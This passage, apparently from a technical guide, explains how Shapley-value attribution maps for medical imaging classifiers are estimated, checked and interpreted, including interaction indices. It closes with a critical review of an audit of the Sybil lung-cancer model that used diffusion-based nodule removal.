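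If a hospital needs maps for thousands of scans, it can train a second network, called an explainer, to produce them. FastSHAP uses KernelSHAP's regression to train the explainer to output values that fit the coalition scores across many images, instead of solving the regression separately for each image. The training needs no exact Shapley values. To make the values sum correctly, FastSHAP divides any shortfall equally among the regions.

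Covert and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to vision transformers, in a method called ViT Shapley. It has two stages of training.

First, like Frye and colleagues, they train a surrogate to predict the classifier's output from partly masked images. The surrogate starts as a copy of the classifier, and they remove patches by attention masking. Without this training, the classifiers worked fairly well with up to a quarter of the patches missing, but their predictions drifted as more were removed.

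Next, they train the explainer. For each training image, they draw 32 coalitions, run the surrogate on them and adjust the explainer so that its values better predict the surrogate's scores. Once trained, the explainer gives a value for every patch and every class in one pass.

They tested the method on MURA, a public collection of bone and joint radiographs labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Training the explainer took about 60 hours on two graphics cards, and producing each map then took about 10 milliseconds. The table gives results for 1,000 radiographs that the classifier had called abnormal. "Insertion" is the average probability as patches are restored from most to least important, and "deletion" is the average as they are removed in that order. "Correlation" compares the summed values of random sets of patches with the drop in probability when those patches are removed.

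| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.707 |
| RISE, which averages over random masks | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.618 |
| Plain gradient | 0.890 | 0.537 | 0.629 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.899 | 0.681 | 0.631 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.897 | 0.796 | 0.201 |
| Random order | 0.849 | 0.847 | – |

ViT Shapley leads by a wide margin on deletion, partly because the tests removed patches with the same surrogate that its explainer was trained on. RISE filled patches with zeros when making its maps, so the tests used a different kind of removal from its own. When Covert and colleagues repeated a deletion test on photographs with a separately trained model, ViT Shapley still did best.

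The explainer's values are approximate. On 100 photographs, their correlation with fully converged KernelSHAP values was nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the others. A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The explainer still takes far less computing than ordinary KernelSHAP, which needed about 120,000 runs to reach the same accuracy, or 40,000 with paired coalitions.

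A learned explainer depends on new scans resembling its training scans. If a hospital changes its scanner, the explainer will still produce a neat map in 10 milliseconds, but the map won't show whether it is wrong, so the analyst has to test the explainer on scans from the new machine. The values also describe the surrogate rather than the original classifier.

### Checking that the estimates have converged

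The analyst can compute the map five or ten times with different seeds, the numbers that start a random generator, so that each run uses a new sample of coalitions. The spread of each region's value can then be compared with the gaps between regions. If one supervoxel scores 0.30 and another 0.25, and both vary by 0.10 between runs, their order is unreliable. Chen and colleagues point out that existing stopping rules are often based only on the size of the variation, which can be small enough to meet the rule while the ranking is still changing. They suggest stopping when further samples are very unlikely to change the ranking.

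Repeating the calculation reveals random error but not bias. DeepSHAP gives the same wrong answer every time if the references stay the same.

*Held-out coalitions.* The analyst sets aside some coalitions, drawn with KernelSHAP's weights, and uses the estimated values to predict their scores. Because of interactions, the average squared error, $L$, is usually above zero even for exact Shapley values. In the chest CT, the exact values miss four scores by 0.5 each, for an average squared error of 0.17.

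The useful quantity is the excess over that minimum, $L^*$. Covert and colleagues prove that it limits the estimation error, and for a single scan whose values sum correctly, their algebra gives an exact relation:

$$\sum_i \big(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i\big)^2 = 2\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M-1}\Big)\,(L - L^*)$$

Here $\hat\phi_i$ is the estimate and $\phi_i$ is the exact value. If two sets of estimates for the same scan both sum correctly, the one with the lower $L$ is closer to the exact values, apart from sampling error in $L$. But the analyst rarely knows the minimum, $L^*$, so $L$ alone doesn't show how close either set is. When Covert and colleagues compared six designs for their explainer, the best and worst differed by less than 1% in $L$, which could be a trivial or a large difference depending on $L^*$.

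*The sum check.* The values should add up to the intact scan's score minus the base score. Many methods guarantee this, so passing says little about their accuracy:

| Method | Does a new seed change the map? | Is the sum correct by design? |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders, all regions together | Yes | Yes |
| Random orders, one region at a time | Yes | No |
| KernelSHAP | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | Only if it changes the references | Yes |
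| GradientSHAP | Yes | Only approximately |
| h-Shap | No | No, the shares always add up to 1 |
| Owen values, including ShapBPT | No | Yes |
| FastSHAP and ViT Shapley | Only after retraining | Yes, after the adjustment |

In the chest CT, values of 10, −10 and 2 would pass the check. It is mainly useful for catching coding mistakes, such as explaining the wrong class or mixing logits with probabilities.

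A map that passes all three checks can still misrepresent the classifier, because the checks only compare the estimates with the exact Shapley values of the game the analyst set up. If missingness bias distorts the coalition scores, for example, those exact values are distorted too, and more sampling only brings the estimates closer to them.

Exact values can also leave out much of what the classifier does. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that Shapley values with conditional sampling can't distinguish between models that differ in their interactions. They suggest using the same data to train an additive model, which sums a separate term for each input. If this model is much less accurate than the original, interactions matter and a map of single values is probably too simple. They found a large accuracy gap when classifying photographs of birds.

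## Reading positive, negative and zero values

A positive Shapley value means that replacing the baseline with the original region raises the chosen score on average, and a negative value means that it lowers the score. The sign also depends on the choice of score, the baseline and the other regions, so it doesn't directly show whether the tissue is diseased.

Some scores reverse the expected sign. On the false-positive score that Brioso and colleagues used, a region that causes stray labels gets a negative value. They rank regions from the highest value to the lowest and treat the top ones as most relevant, so a region with a strongly negative value ranks below one that has no effect.

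### Why a value comes out negative

Quite different situations produce a negative value, and a few extra runs of the classifier can often tell them apart.

The simplest explanation for a negative value is that the region contains something the model treats as evidence against the class. In the invented chest CT, the calcified scar lowers the malignancy logit by 1 regardless of which other regions are present. To check this, the analyst can replace only that region and leave the rest of the scan intact, using two different baselines that don't resemble disease. If the score rises both times, the model probably counts the region against the class.

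A negative value doesn't make a region medical evidence against the disease. Suppose a classifier subtracts the brightness of nearby muscle from the brightness of a lesion to correct for the scanner's settings. If a patient's muscle is unusually bright, it gets a negative value, although its brightness has nothing to do with the disease. An analyst can check whether the two are related by comparing muscle brightness in patients with and without the disease.

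Healthy tissue can get negative values when the baseline resembles disease, as healthy lung did in the emphysema example, where the baseline was air. Air at the edge of the lung can also look like a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. A high base score is a warning sign because the classifier is giving a high disease score to a scan made entirely of baseline content. Recomputing the map with healthy tissue as the baseline should remove these negative values.

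On the probability scale, a region can get a negative value because it supports a competing class. Suppose a classifier chooses between glioma and meningioma, and both logits are 0 when one region is replaced. Restoring the region raises the glioma logit to 1 and the meningioma logit to 3. The probability of glioma falls from 50% to 12%, so the region gets −0.38 on the probability scale and +1 on the glioma logit scale. The same runs produce the logits for every class, so the analyst can check for this without running the classifier again.

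A small negative value may also be sampling error. If the estimate is −0.05 and its standard error is 0.05, the sign is uncertain, and repeating the calculation with new seeds will show whether it holds. In a map of 200 supervoxels that have no real effect, about half the estimates would be slightly negative. Among other checks, Brioso and colleagues tracked how much the whole list of values changed as they added coalitions. This is a sensible test of the whole map, but the largest values dominate the result, so the map can look stable while a small value is still changing sign.

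### Effects that depend on another region

A region can get a negative value even if it lowers the classifier's score only when another region is visible. Suppose region X contains a round spot that looks like a nodule, and region Y contains the tissue next to it, which shows that the spot is a blood vessel running through the slice. The score is 1 if only X is visible and 0 otherwise. Restoring Y before X changes nothing, and restoring it after X lowers the score by 1, so Y gets the average, −0.5.

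X's value of +0.5 is just as easy to misread. Replacing X in the intact scan would leave the score at 0, because Y cancels X's effect.

Opposite effects can also cancel within a single region's value. Suppose a classifier scores a scan 1 if the left and right hippocampus differ in size and 0 if they don't, and a patient's are equally shrunken. The baseline replaces each with a healthy one. Putting one shrunken hippocampus back creates a difference and raises the score from 0 to 1. Putting the other back removes the difference and returns the score to 0. Each region therefore adds 1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, which averages to zero.

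| Regions left intact | Score, nodule-like spot | Score, hippocampi |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of X** | **0.5** | **0** |
| **Shapley value of Y** | **−0.5** | **0** |

Both hippocampi have a value of zero on the map, although changing either one always changes the score by 1. So a zero can mean that the region never affects the score, matches the baseline, or has effects that cancel out.

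To help find such cases, the analyst can compare the change in score from restoring the region alone to a fully replaced scan with the change from restoring it last, when everything else is intact. For Y, these changes are 0 and −1 in the first example, and 1 and −1 in the second. If they differ, the region's effect depends on which other regions are present. Even if they are equal, the effect may vary in the coalitions between those extremes.

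An analyst who samples random orders can also average the absolute values of a region's marginal contributions. That average is 1 for each hippocampus and 0 for a region that never affects the score. It takes no extra runs, since random-order sampling already records every marginal contribution. KernelSHAP doesn't, so it would need additional runs. A region that matches the baseline also averages 0, and only a different baseline can reveal its effect.

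### What colour maps leave out

Many published maps show altered Shapley values. In the chest CT, the original values were 1.5 for each of the two nodules and −1 for the scar. A map of absolute values would show 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so the scar would look like a third, weaker reason to suspect cancer.

Clipping negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does, removes the scar from the map. The remaining values sum to 3, although the score is only 2 above the base score. If the base score is zero, a reader who added them up would calculate a malignancy probability of 95% instead of the model's 88%.

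Rescaling the colours for each image hides the size of the effects. If the largest value is 1.5 in one patient and 0.015 in another, both maps have a region in the deepest red, though the second may show only sampling error. Rescaling from the lowest value to the highest also moves the neutral colour away from zero. In the chest CT, zero would fall 40% of the way up the scale instead of at its midpoint. In a patient whose values were all positive, the lowest would appear in the colour that normally means negative.

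The size of a region can also mislead. An organ map might show a whole liver with a value of 0.2 and a nodule of a few voxels with a value of 1.5, and the reader would notice the liver first.

A better display uses a colour scale with two colours that meet at zero, equal ranges in both directions and the same limits for every patient. It also lists the score, the base score and the numerical values alongside.

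### Predicting how the model would respond to a change

A region's Shapley value measures its effect relative to a baseline, so a positive value on a lesion doesn't imply that a brighter lesion would have scored higher. Suppose a region of brightness $x$ adds $g(x)$ to the score, independently of all other regions. With baseline brightness $b$, its Shapley value is $g(x) - g(b)$, which can be positive even if increasing $x$ would lower $g(x)$.

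Two classifiers can respond identically to a small change in a region's brightness yet give the region Shapley values of opposite sign. For example, a region in a patient's scan might have a brightness of 4, with a baseline of 0. In both classifiers, the region adds 0 to the score at a brightness of 4, and each extra unit of brightness near 4 raises the score by 1. At a brightness of 0, the region adds −2 in one classifier and +2 in the other, so its Shapley value is +2 in the first and −2 in the second.

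Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It applies to every attribution method that is linear and complete, where "complete" means that the values sum to the score minus the base score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both examples. The theorem has two further conditions:

- The question concerns only how the model behaves near the input, while the baseline includes content further away.
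- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input leaves its behaviour elsewhere open. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Now take any rule that turns the attributions into a yes-or-no answer, such as "if the value is positive, brightening the region raises the score". Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers yes, in the worst case over all models for which yes is right. Its specificity is the same for no. The theorem states that

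$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A biased coin can reach this limit, which is what "no better than random guessing" refers to. If the coin lands on "yes" with probability $p$ whatever the model does, its sensitivity is $p$ and its specificity is $1-p$. The theorem concerns the worst models in the class, which training may rarely produce, so it doesn't mean that SHAP maps of real classifiers are wrong half the time. But an analyst who uses the sign to predict the effect of a change needs separate evidence that this works for that classifier.

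Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to identifying spurious features and to recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would produce a better outcome. A hospital looking for shortcuts in a classifier is trying to identify spurious features.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of how a Shapley value can mislead someone who wants to change their score. The model is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population, so the average output is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the input gets a value of +2. That person might try to raise $x$ further, but the score peaks at $x = 1$, so any change would lower it.

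Kumar and colleagues also object to how Shapley values treat models that don't just add up their inputs. If a model multiplies several independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its size. For inputs of 1, 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets about 3.3. The equal split is defensible because replacing any one input with zero makes the product zero, but it doesn't help someone decide which input to change. Adding 1 to the first input doubles the output to 20, while adding 1 to the third raises it only to 11.

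They also object to the comparison itself. When the base score is the average prediction, Shapley values explain why the model gave this output instead of the average one. If a classifier gives nearly every patient a probability close to 5% or 95%, the average may be 50%, a result that no patient gets and no doctor would expect.

### When an irrelevant region outranks a relevant one

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a strict logical definition of relevance. Some sets of features are enough to guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

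*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. On a scan, these could be a scanner's mark and a nodule. If the mark is present, the score is always 1. If it is absent, the score is 1.5 with a nodule and −0.5 without one. Each feature is present in half of all scans, independently of the other, and the scan being explained has both.

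| What is known | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| The mark is present | 1 |
| The nodule is present | 1.25 |
| Both are present | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the mark** | **0** |
| **Shapley value of the nodule** | **0.25** |

When the mark is present, the score is 1 with or without the nodule. But the mark gets a Shapley value of zero, because learning that it is present raises the average score by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes after the nodule, and the two changes cancel. The resulting map would highlight the nodule and leave the mark blank, so an analyst checking for shortcuts could miss the mark. With a fixed baseline that has neither feature, the mark gets 0.5 and the nodule gets 1, so the nodule still ranks higher.

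*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four features. The model outputs 1 only if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. For an input with none of the four, the output is 0. Adding feature 1 leaves it at 0, while adding any one of the others changes it to 1. Yet feature 1 gets the largest Shapley value for this input, 0.172, and the others get −0.120 each. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the opposite signs don't justify this ranking, because feature 1 plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction.

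They then checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. By their counts, the problem affected at most about one in ten of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in at most about one in 600. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with this problem exist for any number of features from four upwards. How often trained medical classifiers behave this way is unknown.

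The disagreement is partly about what "relevant" means. The nodule is irrelevant in the logical sense because the mark guarantees the score. But the nodule still affects the score whenever the mark is missing, and Shapley values include those cases by design.

### Replies to the objections

One response is to keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes a version in which a coalition of fixed features scores 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. A feature gets credit when adding it to a coalition raises the score from 0 to 1. In the example with the mark, the mark gets 1 and the nodule 0, as the critics want.

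This removes the error, but the map can no longer show evidence against the class. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that no region can have a negative value under the new method, and argues that the new values are at least as hard to compute as the old ones. For a scan, the guarantee would have to hold for every possible content of the other regions, a very demanding condition for a deep network. If only the complete scan met it, every region would get the same value and the map would be uninformative. Létoffé and colleagues also cover explanations based on a sample of the model's behaviour, which are more practical but can only show that the prediction held in the sampled cases.

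Another response is to interpret the values more narrowly. A Shapley value measures how much a region's content changes the score compared with the baseline, averaged over all orders in which regions can be added. None of the objections contradicts this, and Kumar and colleagues themselves accept the use of Shapley values in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. But most clinicians instead want to know what the model would do if something specific changed.

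The best way to find out how changing an input would affect the output is to make the change and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely first, and find that running the model repeatedly can then outperform more complex attribution methods. Testing whether a lesion 20 HU brighter would score higher takes two runs. For the four-feature model, changing each feature in turn takes five runs, including one on the original input, and shows that feature 1 can't change the output alone.

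Direct tests cover only the changes the analyst thought of, and an altered scan can still be unlike anything in the training data. If either of two lesions can sustain the score alone, changing one at a time would also miss their effect. A Shapley map can suggest regions to test, but the analyst should also test suspected shortcuts, such as scanner marks, even where the map is blank.

### Wording for a report

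Readers can easily infer more from these values than they support. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP results but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

A report should therefore state the class, the score, the baseline, the regions, the base score and the sampling error. With these details, the sentences on the left below are acceptable, but those on the right need other evidence.

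| A Shapley value supports | A Shapley value alone does not support |
|---|---|
| "Compared with aerated lung, nodule A raised the malignancy logit by 1.5 on average." | "The model diagnosed cancer because of nodule A." |
| "The scar lowered the malignancy logit by 1 on average." | "The scar is evidence that the patient does not have cancer." |
| "The left hippocampus had an average effect of zero." | "The model ignored the left hippocampus." |
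| "Nodule A had a larger average effect than the scar." | "Replacing nodule A would change the score more than replacing the scar." |
| "The lesion raised the score relative to healthy liver." | "A brighter lesion would have scored higher." |
| "The estimate was −0.05, with a standard error of 0.05." | "The region counted against the diagnosis." |

In the invented chest CT, the comparison between nodule A and the scar is false because replacing either one in the intact scan changes the score by 1. An analyst who has run that test can report the result directly: "Replacing nodule A with aerated lung lowered the malignancy logit from 2 to 1."

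## Measuring interactions between regions, with an audit of a lung-cancer model

In the hypothetical chest CT, the Shapley values of nodules A and B don't show that the nodules' effects overlap. An interaction index measures this overlap by assigning a separate value to each pair of regions.

### The pairwise difference

To test whether two regions $i$ and $j$ affect each other, the analyst needs four scores: with both regions intact, with only $i$ intact, with only $j$ intact, and with neither intact.

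$$\Delta_{ij} = v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\varnothing)$$

If the regions act independently, the difference is zero, because restoring both changes the score by the sum of their separate effects. For nodules A and B it is $3 - 2 - 2 + 0 = -1$. Together they raise the logit by 3, which is 1 less than the sum of their separate effects.

This calculation keeps every other region replaced, and the result may change when other regions are visible. The Shapley interaction index therefore averages the difference over every coalition $S$ of the other regions:

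$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of regions. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) explains where the weights come from. If $i$ and $j$ are merged into one player and all the players arrive in random order, the index is the average difference when the merged pair arrives. In the chest CT, the difference for A and B is −1 whether or not the scar is visible, so the index is −1. For either nodule paired with the scar, the index is zero.

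### Making the values add up

Listing this index beside the ordinary Shapley values counts the interaction twice, because each nodule's Shapley value already includes half of it. For the chest CT, the values for the three regions (1.5 + 1.5 − 1) and the pair (−1) add up to 1, but the score is 2 above the base score.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, correct this with what they call n-Shapley values, where n is the size of the largest group that gets its own value. With n = 1 they are ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, each pair gets its interaction index, and each region gives back its half of every interaction it takes part in:

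$$\Phi_{ij} = I_{ij}, \qquad \Phi_i = \phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij}$$

Larger groups need further corrections, whose coefficients are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence of fractions. At every order, the values for all the groups add up to the score minus the base score.

For nodule A, the second-order value is $1.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 2$, which is A's effect when B is absent. The table also shows the formula applied to two pairs from the discussion of negative values: the nodule-like spot and the adjacent tissue that shows it to be a blood vessel, and the two equally shrunken hippocampi.

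| | Nodules A and B | Spot and vessel | Two hippocampi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Second-order values of the regions | 2 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Value of the pair | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The second-order values for the hippocampi show both effects and the interaction that cancels them. The vessel's value of −0.5 comes entirely from its interaction with the spot.

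### Redundancy and synergy

A negative interaction often means that the two regions give the classifier partly redundant information, so each adds less when the other is visible. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, describe the extreme case, in which either of two patches alone raises the score by $m$ and both together also raise it by $m$. The interaction is $m - m - m = -m$.

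A positive interaction often means synergy, where each region adds more when the other is visible. If a classifier outputs 6 when a nodule and an enlarged lymph node are both visible, and 0 otherwise, the pair's interaction is +6 and neither region has any effect alone.

The sign alone doesn't distinguish these cases from others. The vessel has a negative interaction with the spot because it cancels the spot's effect, not because the two carry the same information. Redundant evidence *against* a class gives a positive interaction. If two scars each lower the logit by 1 on their own, but together lower it by only 1.5, their interaction is $-1.5 + 1 + 1 = +0.5$. An analyst therefore has to read a pair's value alongside the values of its members.

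Interactions also depend on whether the score is a logit or a probability. Suppose two lesions each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0, with no interaction. The probabilities are 50% with neither lesion, 88% with one and 98% with both, so on the probability scale the same pair has an interaction of −0.28. This happens only because probabilities flatten near 1.

Missingness bias can also create spurious interactions. If filling any one region lowers the logit by 1, and filling a second lowers it no further, then two regions that the classifier doesn't use have an interaction of +1.

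Redundancy makes Shapley values a poor guide for picking a small set of regions. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, illustrate this with a network that takes four handwritten digits and adds them up, counting repeats once. For the digits 7, 7, 2 and 1, a perfect network outputs 10. The credit for the 7 is split between the two sevens, so each gets a Shapley value of 3.5, while the other digits get 2 and 1. The two highest-ranked digits are therefore both sevens, which together give an output of 7, but a seven and the 2 would give 9.

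Their alternative adds one patch at a time, choosing the one that raises the score most given those already visible. The number of model runs grows only with the square of the number of patches. On photographs, 4% of the patches, chosen this way, were enough for 90% accuracy, compared with 25% when patches were chosen by highest Shapley value. This lead is unsurprising because the method picks patches by nearly the same quantity that the test measures, but the gap does show how much the information in the top Shapley patches overlaps.

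The same approach can help expose shortcuts. Yamauchi and colleagues trained an object detector on photographs, 70% of which had a square marker beside the object. Their version of the patch-by-patch search highlighted both the object and the marker in an example image. Two of the methods they compared it with highlighted only the marker, and a third highlighted almost the whole box around the object.

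### When more than two regions act together

A pairwise explanation has no separate place for an effect that involves three or more regions, so it has to spread that effect over single regions and pairs. Several indices do this in different ways. Suppose a classifier scores 6 when four regions are all intact and 0 otherwise:

| Method | Each of 4 regions | Each of 6 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
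| Shapley values alone | 1.5 | – | 6 |
| Shapley values plus the plain interaction index | 1.5 | 2 | 18 |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | −1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1.2 | 1.8 | 6 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley-Taylor index assigns each region the change in score when that region alone is restored to a fully replaced scan. It divides the rest of the total change in score among the pairs. The value of a pair is its pairwise difference, computed with only the regions that precede both members in a random order intact, and averaged over many such orders.

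Faith-Shap (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. It fits values to regions and pairs of regions so that together the values best predict the scores of all coalitions, while exactly matching the scores of the intact and fully replaced scans.

In this example, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap give the regions negative values, although no region ever lowers the score. Shapley-Taylor avoids that, but its values for single regions depend entirely on scans with almost everything replaced, which are the least like the training data. Tsai and colleagues also object that Shapley-Taylor assigns too much to the pairs.

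The three methods often agree. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, with marginal sampling, they give the same values if the model has no interactions among more regions than the explanation allows. In the chest CT, where regions interact at most two at a time, each method gives 2, 2 and −1 for the regions and −1 for the nodule pair. If two of the methods give clearly different values after allowing for sampling error, an analyst can conclude that larger groups of regions are interacting.

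### Estimating interactions from samples

Two hundred regions form 19,900 pairs, and computing their interaction indices exactly requires the score of every coalition. Sampling random orders works poorly for the Shapley interaction index because each order provides information only about regions that are adjacent in it, so one order updates just 199 pairs, or 1%. For the Shapley-Taylor index, one order can update every pair, but this takes more model runs per order.

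*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) splits the pairwise difference into four averages: over coalitions that contain both regions, only the first, only the second, or neither. It keeps these averages separately for each coalition size. Every coalition belongs to exactly one of the averages for each pair, so a single run of the classifier updates the estimates for all 19,900 pairs. The smallest and largest sizes have few coalitions, so the method runs the classifier on all of them if the budget allows.

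Despite these savings, the estimates still need to be checked. Bordt and von Luxburg tested n-Shapley values on artificial functions in which all the variables in a known group interacted at once. When they averaged each coalition's score over too few reference cases, spurious effects appeared for smaller groups. With enough cases, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way interaction, not measure it precisely. For a scan, using a handful of meaningful regions avoids most of these difficulties.

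### Applying pairwise values to Sybil

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) did this with lung nodules in *Auditing Sybil*. Sybil is a neural network that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one low-dose chest CT. Regina Barzilay's group at MIT developed it (Centre for Credible AI, 2026). Hall's *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?* (2025) describes a study of 18,057 people in which Sybil had an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 for cancer within one year, with mixed results otherwise.

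Sybil outputs a base risk and then adds an amount for each later year. Sobieski and colleagues explain the logit of the base risk, which correlated at about 0.9 or higher with the risk for every year. The players are the annotated nodules. The rest of the scan stays intact in every coalition, so the score with no players is Sybil's score for the same patient without the nodules.

They used two main datasets:

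- *LUNA25* has 4,069 scans from 2,120 patients, with 555 malignant and 5,608 benign nodules. Biopsies confirmed the malignant ones, and the benign ones had been stable for two years. The scans come from the National Lung Screening Trial, which also supplied Sybil's training data.
- *iLDCT* is an internal collection of 243 scans from 145 patients, with more severe disease. Two radiologists outlined its nodules.

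### Removing a nodule with a diffusion bridge

A diffusion model learns to produce images by removing noise in many small steps. An ordinary diffusion model starts from pure noise, while a diffusion bridge can start from a damaged image. Here the damaged image is a cube of the CT scan with a hole where the nodule was. The network fills the hole over 100 steps and leaves the voxels outside it unchanged.

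Sobieski and colleagues trained the network on cubes of 64 voxels a side, cut at random from the screening trial's scans, with smooth random shapes hiding up to 40% of each cube. They didn't need outlines of nodules for this training. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung, so the hidden parts almost always contained other tissue, and the network learned to fill holes with that tissue.

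The audit then proceeds as follows:

1. Fill each nodule's location with synthetic tissue, running the diffusion network once per nodule.
2. Assemble the scan for every coalition by pasting the original nodules back in. With $M$ nodules there are $2^M$ such scans.
3. Run Sybil on each scan.
4. Compute the second-order n-Shapley values from the scores.

A patient with five nodules needs five runs of the diffusion network and 32 runs of Sybil, one for each coalition. Because the audit covers every coalition rather than a sample, the only error in the values comes from the randomness of the fill.

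For LUNA25, the masks were spheres built from each nodule's coordinates. A sphere can miss the spikes that extend from some malignant nodules, and any part it misses would count as background. The radiologists' outlines in iLDCT should reduce this problem.

### Checks on the synthetic tissue

In a test on 3,226 samples with random holes, the fill had a typical error of 125 HU, compared with 279 HU for the better of two existing generative models and 446 HU for filling with the mean. Both existing models scored better on structural similarity, at 0.68 and 0.66 against 0.60. Sobieski and colleagues had to adapt those models to fill holes, so the comparison isn't quite even.

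Two radiologists then looked at 40 cubes, 20 showing real healthy tissue and 20 showing a place where the network had replaced a nodule. They classified 57% correctly, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and they tended to call cubes real. The test was small. Even if both radiologists judged every cube, giving 80 judgements, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 68%. The test also can't show whether Sybil detects traces that people don't see.

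To test whether Sybil responds to the synthetic tissue itself, the researchers also replaced random parts of the lung that contained neither nodules nor areas Sybil attended to. If it did, these replacements should have changed its score too, but the attributions were close to zero. This is the best evidence that missingness bias doesn't explain the nodule results, although it doesn't cover large nodules, where the network's fills are less reliable.

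The values were also stable. When the researchers repeated the calculation five times on iLDCT with new random starting points, most standard deviations were very close to zero.

An appendix compares diffusion fills with four simpler ones: the mean of the whole image, the mean of the unmasked part, the median, and a fixed intensity for lung tissue. The researchers computed the values for each scan with each simple fill. The standard deviation across the four was on average orders of magnitude higher than across the five diffusion runs. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that simple fills give unstable attributions, but they compared five repeats of one method with four different methods. Repeating any one simple fill would give a standard deviation of zero. The appendix does show that the choice among simple fills matters a great deal for Sybil. To show that diffusion fills are less arbitrary,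 the researchers would have to compare several inpainting networks in the same way.

### How well pairs of nodules account for the score

Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil behaves almost exactly like a sum of separate nodule effects and pairwise interactions. Their evidence is $R^2$, calculated over all coalitions of each scan's nodules. It equals 1 if the values predict every coalition's score exactly and 0 if they do no better than the average score. In the chest CT, ordinary Shapley values have an $R^2$ of only 0.91 because they miss the overlap between the nodules, while second-order values have an $R^2$ of 1.

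On both datasets, separate effects alone gave a perfect fit for most scans, and adding pairwise interactions removed nearly all the exceptions. Much of this result is guaranteed in advance, because a formula with as many adjustable values as there are scores can fit them all:

| Nodules | Coalition scores | Values without pairs | Values with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
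| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 37 |

The counts include the base score. With one nodule, separate effects fit perfectly whatever the model does. With two, the pairwise formula does.

LUNA25 has 6,163 nodules in 4,069 scans, an average of 1.5 per scan. If every scan has at least one nodule, as the paper's histogram suggests, then at least 48% of the scans have exactly one and at least 74% have one or two. The fit was measured on the test split, where these shares may differ somewhat. Still, the perfect fit "in the majority of cases" could largely reflect scans with a single nodule, and at most about a quarter of the scans, those with three or more nodules, can test the pairwise formula.

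Even three nodules provide a weak test. If a model responded only when all three were present, its behaviour would be a pure three-way interaction, yet second-order values would still reach an $R^2$ of 0.81.

The results do provide some evidence, because scans with two nodules can test whether separate effects are enough, and scans with three or more can test the pairwise formula. Poor fits were rare after the pairwise terms were added, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining ones to unusually large nodules that the diffusion network couldn't replace well. Reporting $R^2$ separately for scans with three, four and five or more nodules would show how far the claim holds.

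The paper's printed formula for the second-order values is the plain interaction index, so anyone repeating the analysis with it would get values that generally do not add up to the score of the intact scan. The near-perfect fit implies that the researchers computed the corrected values. They also describe n-Shapley values as the unique least-squares fit, but with four or more nodules the best weighted fit is Faith-Shap, as the four-region example shows. The reported $R^2$ may therefore slightly understate how well a pairwise formula could fit.

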